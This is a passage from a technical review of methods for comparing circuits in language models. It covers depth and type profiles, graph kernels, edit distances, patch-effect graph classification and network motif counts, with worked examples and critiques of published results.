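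Base rates matter even more for edges. In GPT-2 small, 28,512 edges, or 88%, run from head to head, and only 66 run from one MLP block to another, so a random selection of edges would look like a circuit built almost entirely from attention. Part of this imbalance arises because each connection into a head counts as three edges, one each for its query, key and value inputs. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) also counts them this way. Counting the three as one lowers the head-to-head share to 82%. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) merges low-level edges this way before ranking them, so edge-type shares from its circuits aren't directly comparable with shares from an unmerged graph.

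A model's depth also affects these profiles. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that edges skipping at least one layer made up 62.2% of the edges in circuits from Pythia-70M, which has 6 layers, and 88.7% in circuits from Pythia-410M, which has 24. The extra layers alone would produce roughly this difference, so it may not reflect a change in how the larger model computes. Among all pairs of different layers in a model with *L* layers, the share that are not adjacent is 1 − 2/*L*, which gives 67% for 6 layers and 92% for 24.

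Pythia-160M has the same number of layers and heads as GPT-2 small, so base rates cannot explain a difference between their type profiles. For tasks that involve comparing numbers, *Beyond Patching* (2026) found two attention heads in GPT-2 small, but five heads and an MLP component in the last two layers of Pythia-160M. The type profiles reflect a real difference here. However, the MLP component does not specialize in comparing numbers, as it contributed at least as much to subject-verb agreement.

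### Depth curves and the choice of extraction method

Most of Li and Subramani's circuits were concentrated in the later layers, though they used early layers more under EAP-IG than under RelP. The EAP-IG curves for the two Gemma models were the closest to the diagonal, with average gaps of 0.15 and 0.11, compared with 0.28 to 0.31 for the Llama and Qwen models. This follows from the type profile, because a circuit made up of nearly all the MLP blocks, one per layer, has a nearly straight curve whatever the task. Separate curves for heads and MLP blocks would avoid this, and the curve for heads would probably be more informative.

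Circuit size also affects the curves, even though they show only shares. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of components, the circuits were in earlier layers in every model, except for the Gemma models' addition circuits, which were mostly in the last few layers. Larger circuits were more evenly spread. A small circuit from one model and a large one from another would therefore differ in depth even if both models ranked their components the same way.

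The extraction method had a larger effect than the task. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task in the same model had an average IoU of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. In Gemma 2 2B, switching from EAP-IG to RelP lowered the average MLP share from 93.5% to 43%, a total variation of 0.51 for the same model and tasks. The total variation between Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B under EAP-IG was 0.01. Comparing models is therefore of little use unless both circuits were extracted with the same method.

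The opposite risk is that circuits with similar type profiles may overlap only partly. In Llama-3.2-3B, the average MLP share was similar under the two methods, at 34% for EAP-IG and 37% for RelP. But in the two Llama models, the circuits that the methods found for the same task had an IoU of only 0.15 to 0.45.

Two circuits may also have matching profiles because they include components that every task uses. Li and Subramani's EAP-IG circuits were consistent across prompts (a median of 88.6% of the components selected for a prompt belonged to the task's circuit) but hardly specific to their tasks. Knocking out a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than knocking out another task's circuit. For RelP circuits, the difference was 5.4 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in all six circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention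 heads, one of which sent most of its attention to the beginning-of-text token.

When the units were single MLP neurons, the gap rose to 29.4 points, but a median of only 3.9% of the neurons selected for a prompt belonged to the task's circuit. Component profiles are stable but may contain little information about the task. Neurons are more closely tied to the task, but they vary too much to summarize well.

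### What the summaries lose when the components do match

Depth profiles can distinguish model families. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, the influence of an irrelevant number in the prompt ran through the middle and late layers in Qwen2.5-7B, but through earlier layers in Llama-3.1-8B, where it dropped sharply after the midpoint. Instruction tuning left each family's profile broadly the same but changed which edges mattered most, a change that a comparison by depth alone would have missed.

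Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, measured both coarse and fine similarity between autoregressive models and the masked diffusion models trained from them. An autoregressive model writes text from left to right, one token at a time. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. Kong and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with Dream-7B, and LLaMA-2-7B with DiffuLLaMA-7B. As with other fine-tuned models, components correspond one to one within each pair, so exact overlap can be used to check the coarser summaries.

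They used four tasks. Two of them, recipient naming and completing a sentence with a later year, can be solved from the preceding text. The other two depend on the whole sequence. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and in infilling, it supplies a missing phrase. For each task and pair of models, they took 500 prompts that both models answered correctly, ranked each model's edges with EAP-IG and kept the top 1,000. They then computed the IoU of those edges, the IoU of the 100 components with the highest total scores, and the mean layer of attribution.

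| Task | Pair | Edge IoU | Component IoU | Mean layer, autoregressive | Mean layer, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient naming | Qwen/Dream | 0.193 | 0.105 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Recipient naming | LLaMA/DiffuLLaMA | 0.088 | 0.124 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Later year | Qwen/Dream | 0.290 | 0.515 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Later year | LLaMA/DiffuLLaMA | 0.054 | 0.117 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen/Dream | 0.008 | 0.093 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
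| Countdown | LLaMA/DiffuLLaMA | 0.032 | 0.081 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
| Infilling | Qwen/Dream | 0.225 | 0.429 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| Infilling | LLaMA/DiffuLLaMA | 0.018 | 0.124 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

On Countdown, both the coarse and fine measures show that the circuits changed a great deal. Qwen and Dream share only about 16 of their top 1,000 edges, and the mean layer fell by nearly 12. As a fraction of total layers (28 in Qwen and 32 in LLaMA), mean depth fell from 0.59 to 0.17 in the Qwen pair and from 0.53 to 0.17 in the LLaMA pair. (An appendix table in the paper gives 0.15 for Dream because it divides by 32 instead of 28.) An ablation test supports this shift to earlier layers. Knocking out the selected early-layer components cut accuracy on Countdown from 91.2% to 35.2%, while knocking out the same number of random or later components left it at 89.4%. These results cover only the problems that both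 models could solve, about a fifth of the Countdown set.

On recipient naming, the mean layer moved by less than three layers in both pairs, even though further training replaced most of the top edges. Dream's top 1,000 edges include only about 324 of Qwen's, and DiffuLLaMA's include about 162 of LLaMA's. Removing the shared edges reduced accuracy to 28.1%, while removing the same number of other edges left it at about 92%. Mean depth therefore cannot distinguish a circuit that kept some edges and replaced others from one that stayed the same.

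The infilling result for Qwen and Dream is harder to trust. An IoU of 0.429 means that the two models share 60 of their top 100 components, which is hard to reconcile with a ten-layer drop in the mean layer. The paper's own check on the number of diffusion steps gives Dream a mean layer of about 10.6 on this task, rather than 3.8. The drop would then be about three layers, which is more consistent with the overlap.

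The depth summary loses detail but is much steadier than edge IoU. When Kong and colleagues varied the number of retained edges from 50 to 1,000, the edge IoU for Countdown in the Qwen pair ranged from 0.008 to 0.041, but attribution was always much earlier in the diffusion model. They also repeated recipient naming with a different corrupted prompt, apparently for the same pair. The edge IoU rose from 0.193 to 0.390, while the mean layer was 2.9 layers later in the diffusion model both times.

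The two overlap columns in this table require two models with the same architecture. Without these columns, someone comparing LLaMA and DiffuLLaMA on recipient naming would have only the mean layers, 18.2 and 19.8, which do not show that more than four fifths of the strongest edges changed.

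## What do graph kernels and edit distances compare?

Graph kernels and edit distances compare the connections between components, which summaries by layer and component type do not. A graph kernel breaks each graph into small pieces, counts the pieces and compares the counts. An edit distance is the smallest number of changes that turns one graph into the other. Neither requires a list of corresponding components, but both work much better when the components have labels that apply to both models.

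### Relabelling and counting

The best-known kernel for labelled graphs is the Weisfeiler-Lehman subtree kernel, which Shervashidze, Schweitzer and colleagues (2011), in *Weisfeiler-Lehman Graph Kernels*, based on a 1968 test for whether two graphs have identical wiring. Applied to circuits, it has five steps:

1. Give every node a starting label, such as its type.
2. Count how often each label occurs in each graph.
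3. Give every node a new label that combines its current label with the list of its neighbours' current labels. Two nodes get the same new label only if both parts agree exactly.
4. Count the new labels, then repeat step 3 for a chosen number of rounds.
5. Collect the counts from all rounds in one vector for each graph, φ(*G*), and compare the vectors.

The kernel's value *k*(*A*, *B*) is the inner product φ(*A*)·φ(*B*), which is the sum, over all labels, of the product of the two graphs' counts. This value grows with the size of the graphs, so it needs normalizing, usually by dividing it by √(*k*(*A*, *A*) · *k*(*B*, *B*)). The result is 1 for two graphs with the same counts and 0 for two with no label in common. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) normalizes a variant of the kernel this way to compare features learned from a model's activations.

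Shervashidze and colleagues define the kernel for undirected graphs. Edges in a circuit have a direction, so a component's "neighbours" can mean the nodes that feed it, the nodes it feeds, or both. The calculation below uses only the nodes that feed a component.

With types as starting labels, circuit A has one embedding, three heads, one MLP block and one output. Circuit B has the same, except that it has five heads. The inner product is 1 + 3·5 + 1 + 1 = 18, and the graphs' products with themselves are 12 and 28, so the similarity before any relabelling is 18/√(12·28), or 0.98. One round of relabelling produces these counts:

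| Label after one round | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding, no inputs | 1 | 1 |
| Head with the embedding as input | 1 | 2 |
| Head with one head as input | 2 | 2 |
| Head with two heads as input | 0 | 1 |
| MLP block with one head as input | 1 | 1 |
| Output with one head and one MLP block as input | 1 | 0 |
| Output with two heads and one MLP block as input | 0 | 1 |

The new labels add 8 to the inner product, 8 to A's product with itself and 12 to B's. The similarity falls to 26/√(20·40), or 0.92, because B's doubled heads create labels that match nothing in A. B's induction head has two heads as input where A's has one, and B's output also has one more input than A's.

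Further rounds make the effect worse. After *h* rounds, a node's label describes every path of up to *h* steps that leads into it, so one doubled head near the start of a circuit changes the labels of nodes up to *h* steps downstream. The similarity of A and B falls from 0.82 after two rounds to 0.73 after three, although the circuits have not changed. For circuits with doubled heads, one or two rounds are probably enough.

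The kernel's main practical advantage is speed. Its running time is proportional to the number of edges times the number of rounds, so it can handle circuits with thousands of edges. Shervashidze and colleagues note that earlier kernels took time at least cubic in the number of nodes in the worst case.

### What should the starting labels be?

Type labels are the safest choice for comparing circuits from different models, since every transformer has heads and MLP blocks, but they give very little information about what each component does. In a third circuit, the embedding feeds a chain of three heads, the last head feeds an MLP block, and only the MLP block feeds the output. With type labels and one round, this circuit's similarity to circuit A is 0.95, higher than B's 0.92, regardless of what its three heads do.

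More specific labels can be made from the type and the quarter of the model's depth, as in the binned overlap above, or from roles, which require a separate test of what each head does. For A and B, they give these similarities:

| Starting label | No relabelling | One round | One round, B rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Type and depth quarter | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Role | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

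The last column is for the rewired version of B from the comparison of edge types, in which the previous-token head in layer 4 feeds a mover head instead of the induction head. The rewiring does not change the similarity to A under type labels, but it increases it under the other two kinds of label. It does so because the induction head now has one input, as it does in A, so its label matches again. This match raises the kernel's similarity score more than the mover head's new input lowers it.

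Depth labels also bring back the problem of bin boundaries in a more serious form. If a head crosses a boundary, its label changes in every round, and so do the labels of the nodes it feeds.

### Blind spots of relabelling

Both the drop from 0.98 to 0.92 and the misplaced reward for rewiring come from the requirement that neighbourhoods match exactly. *A Generalized Weisfeiler-Lehman Graph Kernel* (2021) calls this a severe drawback of the whole family of kernels, because they treat two nodes with nearly identical neighbourhoods as no more alike than two with entirely different ones. The paper proposes measuring the distance between the tree-shaped neighbourhoods that the labels represent, so that near matches get partial credit.

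An older subtree kernel by Ramon and Gärtner is also more lenient because it compares all matching subsets of two neighbourhoods. B's induction head would still match A's on one of its two inputs. However, the kernel's running time grows with 4 to the power of the largest number of neighbours any node has. That factor is about a trillion for 20 neighbours, which is not many for a late component in a real circuit.

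A simpler fix for doubled heads is to record only which labels occur among a node's inputs, not how often. A head with two heads as input then gets the same label as a head with one. With this change, the similarity of A and B under type labels stays at 0.98 after one round. Under role labels it is 0.94 for the original B and 0.92 for the rewired one, so the original now correctly ranks as more similar to A. However, the kernel can no longer distinguish a component that takes input from one head from a component that combines ten heads of the same kind.

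A further limitation remains even with perfect labels and any number of rounds. Suppose two circuits each have two parallel chains, in which a previous-token head feeds an induction head and the induction head feeds a mover head. In one circuit, each mover also reads the previous-token head in its own chain. In the other, it reads the previous-token head in the other chain. Every node has the same kinds of inputs as its counterpart, and so do those inputs, all the way back to the embedding. The kernel therefore gives the two circuits a similarity of exactly 1, although only the first has heads that feed a mover both directly and through an induction head. (Counting three-node patterns would tell them apart.)

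*Global Weisfeiler-Lehman Graph Kernels* (2017) notes that the relabelling procedure can still distinguish almost all graphs, but circuits built from several copies of the same few parts are more likely than most graphs to be exceptions.

### Graphlets and spectra

Some descriptors of a graph's shape need no labels. A graphlet is a small subgraph, usually with three to five nodes, and a graphlet kernel compares how often each possible wiring of that size occurs in two graphs. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) tried a graphlet kernel to compare graphs of legal decision rules written by a language model with reference versions. All the similarities were above 0.95, so the kernel could not separate better methods from worse ones. The paper instead used a shortest-path kernel, which counts pairs of nodes by their labels and the distance between them. Graphlet counts may well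 be too similar to be useful for circuits too, because sparse graphs tend to consist largely of the same short chains and forks.

Spectral descriptors summarize a graph by the eigenvalues of its normalized Laplacian, **I** − **D**^(−1/2) **A** **D**^(−1/2), where **A** records which nodes share an edge, **D** holds each node's number of edges on its diagonal, and **I** is the identity matrix. These eigenvalues reflect the graph's overall shape. For example, the number of eigenvalues equal to 0 is the number of disconnected parts, and values close to 0 mean that removing a few edges would split the graph. The eigenvalues don't depend on how the nodes are numbered, so comparing them doesn't require matching nodes across models. But the standard version ignores the direction of the edges, and different graphs can have the same eigenvalues. A graph also has as many eigenvalues as nodes, so comparing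 circuits of different sizes requires summarizing the eigenvalues, for example in a histogram.

### Edit distance

The graph edit distance is the lowest total cost of the edits that turn one graph into another. *Function-Described Graphs for Structural Pattern Recognition* (2016) attributes a standard version to Sanfeliu and Fu, who in 1983 allowed six operations: inserting, deleting or relabelling a node or an edge. Each operation has a fixed cost.

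If every operation counts as 1 and nodes have type labels, the edit distance between A and B is 6. We can turn A into B by adding a second previous-token head, with edges from the embedding and to the induction head, and a second mover head, with edges from the induction head and to the output. No shorter sequence of operations exists, because B has exactly two more nodes and four more edges than A.

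Nothing has to be deleted or relabelled, so B contains a complete copy of A. A single similarity score does not show this, because two circuits that each have something the other lacks could also have a kernel value of 0.92. The list of edits, or edit path, shows both that B contains A and which parts B adds.

*Graph Edit Distance with General Costs Using Neural Set Divergence* (2024) notes that if insertions and deletions have different costs, the distance from one graph to another can differ from the distance back, and that suitable costs make the distance a test of whether one graph contains the other. If insertions are free and every other edit costs 1, the distance from A to B is 0 and the distance from B to A is 6. This test resembles recall but is stricter, because B must contain all of A's edges connected in the same way, not just the same edge labels.

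The edit path is also more useful than the distance for the rewired B. That circuit also contains a copy of A, since the previous-token head in layer 5 still feeds the induction head. It has two more nodes and four more edges than A, so its distance from A is again 6. Only the edit path shows that one of the added edges now runs directly from a previous-token head to a mover head, a connection that A does not have.

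The main obstacle is computing the edit distance exactly, which requires finding the best pairing of the two graphs' nodes. *Graph Kernels* (2020), a survey, describes this problem as NP-complete in general, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as graphs grow. There are only 60 ways to assign A's three heads to different heads in B, but about 7 × 10²⁵ for circuits with 20 and 30 heads.

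*GRAIL* (2025) puts the practical limit at about ten nodes for computing exact edit paths to train neural networks that predict them. The study of legal decision graphs abandoned edit distance because some of its graphs were too large. Approximate methods exist, but even a good approximation is hard to guarantee. More specific labels can greatly reduce the number of options to search by restricting pairs to heads in the same quarter of the depth or with the same role. But they also introduce relabelling costs, so researchers have to decide whether moving a head to the next quarter should cost as much as deleting it.

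Some measures called edit distances avoid the search. *Reforming the Mechanism* (2026), which compares weighted circuits for different reasoning patterns, adds up the absolute differences between two circuits' weights on each edge and divides by the sum of the larger weight on each edge. The result is 1 minus a weighted IoU. It is quick to compute, but it requires the two circuits to have the same edge names, so it cannot compare circuits from models with different architectures.

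The same paper's optimal-transport distance is more promising for that purpose. It is an earth mover's distance between the two circuits' edge weights, and the penalty for moving weight between two edges can depend on their layers and types. It would apply to two different models if it used relative depths instead of layers and left out head numbers. But it compares edges one at a time, so it does not show whether they form the same paths.

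### Evidence from patch-effect graphs

*Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability* (Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri, 2026) reports the most detailed test of these methods on a language model. It examines whether graphs built from activation patching contain enough information to identify the experiment that produced them.

The experiments mainly used GPT-2 small and the task of naming the recipient. They compared two ways of corrupting the prompt: replacing a name with a distractor and swapping both names. For each corrupted prompt, they restored one internal activation at a time to its value from the clean prompt and recorded how much the correct name's score changed.

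Each node in these graphs is the residual stream at one layer and one token position, rather than a head or MLP block, which gives 120 nodes in GPT-2 small. An edge's weight is the correlation across prompts between the effects of patching its two nodes. Edges only run forwards, and each node keeps its five strongest. Two nodes can therefore share an edge because their effects are correlated, even if neither influences the other.

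For each kind of corruption, Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri created 100 pairs of prompts. They built 32 training graphs by repeatedly resampling three quarters of the available prompts, and 32 test graphs from separate prompts. They then converted each graph into a list of numbers and trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to recognize the corruption from the list. Guessing would be right half the time. They compared several kinds of list:

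- Fixed edge positions give every possible edge its own entry. With 120 nodes there are 14,280 entries, which record whether the edge is present and whether its weight is positive or negative.
- Weisfeiler-Lehman features count labels as described above. The starting labels contain the layer, token position and type, and there are about 18,500 features.
- Graphlet features count the ways in which three nodes can be wired together, using 38 numbers.
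- Spectral features summarize the Laplacian's eigenvalues and eigenvectors in 96 numbers.

They repeated the experiment with three random seeds and with DistilGPT-2, a smaller, six-layer model. They also ran a balanced version on GPT-2 small and a larger version with 500 prompt pairs per corruption but only one seed.

| Accuracy | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT-2 | Balanced | 500 prompt pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
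| Fixed edge positions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weisfeiler-Lehman | 0.91 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Graphlets | 0.76 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Spectral | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Raw patching effects, no graph | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Surface cues in the prompt | 1.00 | – | 0.55 | – |

In the main comparison, accuracy fell as the features kept less information about where each edge was. Shuffling the edges' targets reduced the accuracy of a weighted version of the fixed-position features from 0.97 to 0.51, so that version depended on which nodes the edges connected. A graph neural network that learned its own features reached only 0.61, probably because it had so few graphs to learn from.

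However, the main comparison is seriously confounded because the two corruptions leave different numbers of each name in the prompt. A classifier given only six surface cues from the text was also right every time, so the graphs may reflect nothing more than this difference in wording.

Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri therefore added the balanced comparison, in which both corrupted prompts contain the correct name twice and the distractor once. Surface cues fell to 0.55, close to guessing, while every type of graph feature in the table reached 1.00. This is much stronger evidence that the graphs reflect what happens inside the model. The balanced comparison may not remove every difference in wording, though, because in the paper's heatmaps the prompts for one corruption have 11 token positions and those for the other have 10.

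The balanced comparison also undermines the ranking of the features, because spectral features rose from chance to perfect accuracy. In a run with five times as many prompts, spectral accuracy also rose, from 0.50 to 0.91, and graphlet accuracy rose from 0.76 to 0.99, presumably because the correlations were less noisy. That run used the confounded pair of corruptions, so it is weak evidence about the model's mechanism. It does suggest that overall shape is informative, though more sensitive to noise.

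Accuracy with the Weisfeiler-Lehman features varied with the model, the classifier and the definition of the edges. It was 0.91 on the main comparison, but fell to 0.69 in DistilGPT-2 and to 0.61 in GPT-2 small with a different classifier. When the edge weights were partial correlations, which remove the influence of the other nodes, accuracy on the main comparison fell to 0.55, while accuracy with fixed edge positions stayed at 0.99. Exact matching probably explains this drop, because one changed edge alters the labels of the nodes it connects, and later rounds spread the change further.

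Two harder tests used four experiments each, so chance accuracy was 0.25. The first combined two corruptions of recipient naming with two induction tasks. Accuracy was 0.71 with Weisfeiler-Lehman features, 0.75 with fixed edge positions and 0.50 with surface cues. The second test replaced one of the recipient-naming corruptions with the later-year task, and accuracy was 0.59 with Weisfeiler-Lehman features, 0.73 with fixed edge positions and 0.76 with surface cues. Different tasks use different words, so text alone is a strong baseline for telling tasks apart.

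It is also unclear how causal the edges are. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri tested 50 of the strongest edges by patching both ends. Restoring the first node changed the activation at the second by an average of 0.37 on their scale, compared with 0.12 for random edges. But the strongest edges accounted for no more of the effect on the model's answer than random ones (0.02 against 0.07, with a very large spread for the random edges). They describe a graph built entirely from paired patching as a next step, since it would need about 7,000 pairs of patches per prompt.

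One limitation of the study as a guide to comparing models is that its most reliable features are the hardest to use across models. Fixed edge positions require both graphs to have the same nodes, but GPT-2 small has 120 nodes and DistilGPT-2 has 66. Weisfeiler-Lehman labels contain layer numbers, which would need rescaling. Of the features in the table, only graphlets and spectra could be compared between the two models without changes, and these did worst in the main comparison.

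Each classifier was also trained and tested on graphs from a single model. The DistilGPT-2 result therefore shows that the method works in a second model, but not that the two models have similar graphs.

The raw patching effects did at least as well as the best graph features in all three comparisons that tested both, and slightly better in both four-way tests, where they scored 0.76. Turning the effects into a graph makes them easier to inspect, but on this evidence it adds no information about which experiment they came from.

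### Has anyone scored two models this way?

No published study appears to have used a graph kernel to directly compare task circuits from two language models. The closest work uses another measure, compares something larger than a circuit, or studies image models.

*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) compares circuits across GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models by the intersection over union (IoU) of their edges. The nodes are features learned from the models' MLP computations, matched across models by correlated activations. On modular arithmetic, IoU was 0.71 between GPT-2 and Pythia and 0.82 between Llama-7B and Llama-70B. On pronoun resolution, it was 0.38 between GPT-2 and Llama.

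These scores are hard to reconcile with the circuits' sizes. On modular arithmetic, Uddin and colleagues list 3,412 edges for Llama-7B and 8,923 for Llama-70B. If each edge can match at most one edge in the other circuit, the IoU cannot exceed 3,412/8,923, or 0.38. A score of 0.82 is possible only if the alignment merged many edges or the comparison used different circuits from the ones listed. The circuits also leave out attention heads.

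*Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) matched graphs across GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5, but each graph covered the whole model's activity on a text. Encoders were trained to recognize which graphs from two models came from the same text. On new texts, they scored 87 to 92 between model families, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. These scores show that the graphs contain information that can be aligned between models, but not that any particular task uses the same wiring in both. A trained encoder can also learn to map between two quite different graphs, whereas a kernel compares them directly, without learning a mapping.

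The closest use of a kernel is in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026), where Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues study image classifiers. For each class of object, such as dogs or guitars, they extracted one circuit from photographs and others from paintings, cartoons or sketches. They compared the circuits with three kernels, based on small trees, random walks and optimal transport. Their final score is the average similarity between circuits for the same class minus the average for different classes.

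Across 48 trained models, the ranking by this score had a correlation of 0.88 with the ranking by accuracy on an unfamiliar style of image, compared with 0.58 for a common measure based on activations. The correlation also depended on the kernel. In a test of how many styles the score needs, it was about 0.89 with small trees, 0.82 with optimal transport and 0.75 with random walks. Most of these comparisons were within one model, but in one experiment Banerjee and colleagues trained separate networks on images that shifted gradually from paintings to photographs. The networks' circuits became steadily less similar as the images diverged. The networks in each comparison had the same architecture and starting weights, so they were much easier to compare than two unrelated language models.

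The subtraction in their score would be worth adopting for language models. With type labels, a chain of arbitrary heads can score 0.95 against circuit A, so a high kernel value for two recipient-naming circuits is weak evidence of similarity by itself. It would be stronger evidence if each circuit scored clearly lower against the other model's circuits for different tasks.

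## What do counts of small wiring patterns show?

Graphlet counts can match just because some wiring patterns are common in almost any graph. Motif analysis therefore compares each pattern's count in a network with its count in randomized versions of that network. In *Network Motifs*, Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues (2002) introduced the method for networks of genes, neurons, species and electronic parts. They defined a motif as a pattern that occurs significantly more often in the real network than in the randomized ones.

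### From counts to a profile

For patterns of three nodes, the method has four steps:

1. Find every set of three connected nodes and record which of the 13 possible patterns it forms.
2. Make random versions of the graph by repeatedly picking two edges, X₁→Y₁ and X₂→Y₂, and swapping their targets to give X₁→Y₂ and X₂→Y₁. Every node keeps its number of incoming and outgoing edges, so this is a degree-preserving null model.
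3. Count the patterns in the random graphs, usually 1,000 of them.
4. For each pattern, compute the z-score, (*N*_real − *N*_rand)/SD. *N*_real is the count in the real graph, and *N*_rand and SD are the mean and standard deviation of the counts in the random graphs.

The best-known motif is the feed-forward loop, in which one node influences another both directly and through a third. Milo and colleagues found 40 of these loops in the gene-regulation network of the bacterium *E. coli*. The random versions of the network had 7 on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and the z-score was about 10. They warn that the method would miss a pattern that matters for a network's function but is not unusually common.

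Z-scores also grow with the size of the network. Three electronic circuits of the same type, with 122, 252 and 512 nodes, had z-scores of 9, 18 and 38 for the same three-node pattern. Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues introduced the significance profile in *Superfamilies of Evolved and Designed Networks* (2004) to compare networks of different sizes. It divides each z-score by the square root of the sum of the squared z-scores, so that only their relative sizes matter. They found that unrelated networks fell into a few groups with very similar profiles. One group contained protein signalling networks, the genetic networks that control development, and the wiring of neurons.

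### Only four patterns can occur

All edges in a circuit point forward, which rules out 9 of the 13 patterns. Eight of these contain a two-way edge and the ninth is a cycle of three nodes. The other four can all occur in a circuit:

| Pattern | Edges | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | X→Y→Z | 4 | 9 |
| Fan-out | X→Y, X→Z | 0 | 2 |
| Fan-in | X→Z, Y→Z | 0 | 3 |
| Feed-forward loop | X→Y→Z, X→Z | 1 | 1 |

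In both circuits, the feed-forward loop consists of the last mover head, the MLP block and the output. The cosine of the two lists of counts is 37/√(17 · 95), or 0.92. It would be 1 if the lists were in the same proportions and 0 if they had no pattern in common.

This score is weak evidence of similarity because four counts cannot distinguish many designs. In the rewired version of B, where a previous-token head feeds a mover head instead of the induction head, the counts are 8, 2, 3 and 1, and the cosine with A is 0.91. The chain of three arbitrary heads from the comparison of kernels scores 0.97, higher than B, because A is also mostly a chain.

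Labels help here, as they do with kernels. If two patterns match only when their nodes also have the same labels, the cosines with circuit A become:

| Labels | B | B rewired | Chain of three other heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Type | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Role | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0 |

The last column assumes that none of the three heads has a role that occurs in A. Type labels are enough to reveal the chain, but the original B ranks clearly above the rewired one only with role labels. *Motif Counting in Complex Networks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys algorithms for counting patterns in graphs with several types of node, so labels should not be an obstacle in practice. However, the number of possible patterns rises quickly with the number of labels, and a small circuit will contain few copies of each.

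### Doubled heads look like a different design

When circuit B uses two heads where A uses one, the extra head creates a diamond, in which one node feeds two others and both feed a fourth. B has two diamonds, one from the embedding through the two previous-token heads to the induction head, and one from the induction head through the two mover heads to the output. A three-node count includes each diamond only as separate pieces, namely two chains, one fan-out, and one fan-in. The two diamonds therefore account for both of B's fan-outs and two of its three fan-ins.

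The effect grows quickly with the number of copies. Suppose one circuit has a single head between two nodes, and another has ten heads in its place, all with the same input and output. The first circuit has one chain, while the second has 10 chains, 45 fan-outs and 45 fan-ins, so the cosine similarity between their counts is 0.16. Larger models often use more heads of the same kind, so this effect could easily hide any real similarity in design.

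Chen, Matejek and colleagues describe a general version of this problem. A pattern can have a high count just because many of its copies share most of their nodes and edges, and they consider the usual significance test misleading then. Milo and colleagues partly guarded against this by requiring a motif to have at least four copies that share no nodes. By that rule, neither A nor B can contain a three-node motif, because four separate copies need twelve nodes.

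Counting four-node patterns would identify the diamonds directly. Milo and colleagues counted them and found that the diamond, which they call "bi-parallel", is a motif in the wiring of a worm's neurons, all seven food webs they studied and some electronic circuits. There are 199 connected four-node patterns, of which 24 can occur in an acyclic graph. A more direct solution for language model circuits would be to merge heads that have the same role, inputs and outputs before counting.

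### Random graphs for a circuit

The standard null model also needs adjusting, because swapping edges can produce graphs that no transformer could contain. In circuit A, for example, swapping the targets of E→2 and 9→MLP10 gives E→MLP10 and 9→2, and the second of these creates a cycle among the heads in layers 2, 5 and 9. A suitable null model would allow a swap only if both new edges run from an earlier layer to a later one.

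With that restriction, the invented pair is too small for the method. Circuit A cannot be rewired while keeping the same number of inputs and outputs at each node, because only the embedding can feed the head in layer 2, only that head can feed the one in layer 5, and so on up to the output. Circuit B can be rewired in three ways, but each contains exactly one feed-forward loop, as B does. The standard deviation is 0 for both circuits, so the z-score for feed-forward loops is undefined. Circuits with hundreds of edges have far more possible rewirings, but very sparse ones could have a similar problem.

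Rewiring that keeps the edges in order may still not give a fair baseline. Artzy-Randrup, Fleishman and colleagues (2004), in *Comment on "Network Motifs" and "Superfamilies of Evolved and Designed Networks"*, showed that motifs can appear in networks built without regard to them. They connected 900 nodes on a grid at random, with nearby nodes more likely to be connected. Feed-forward loops, diamonds and a third pattern were all significantly more common than in the rewired versions, because the rewiring ignored distance.

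Their second test is even closer to a transformer. They grew networks one node at a time, with new nodes preferring to attach to well-connected ones. Feed-forward loops were always significantly more common than in the rewired graphs when every edge ran from an older node to a newer one, and significantly rarer when the edges had random directions. Circuits, like the networks in the first version, cannot contain cycles, so we should expect them to have more feed-forward loops than the standard null model, and we can learn little from that excess about what a circuit does.

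The choice of null model also affects comparisons between circuits from different models. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues point out that using the same unsuitable null model for different networks can make them look alike. For instance, if components in both models mostly connect to others at a similar depth, a null model that ignores depth will give both circuits the same apparent motifs.

### Ninety-nine attribution graphs

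The largest application of motif analysis to language models so far uses attribution graphs instead of circuits of heads and MLP blocks. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) introduced the method for making these graphs. The method replaces a model's MLP blocks with a more interpretable component trained to imitate them, then estimates how the component's learned features influence one another on a single prompt. The features are the graph's nodes, and the estimated influences are its edges.

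Neuronpedia, an online platform that hosts such graphs, lists a tool called Circuit-Motifs by Michael J. Kenney among its community projects. Its results appear in an unreviewed forum post, which the forum automatically rejected under its rule against work written by a language model or with heavy help from one. Nobody seems to have checked the numbers, though the rejection is not direct evidence that they are wrong. No reviewed study of the same question appears to exist. According to the post, the code is open source.

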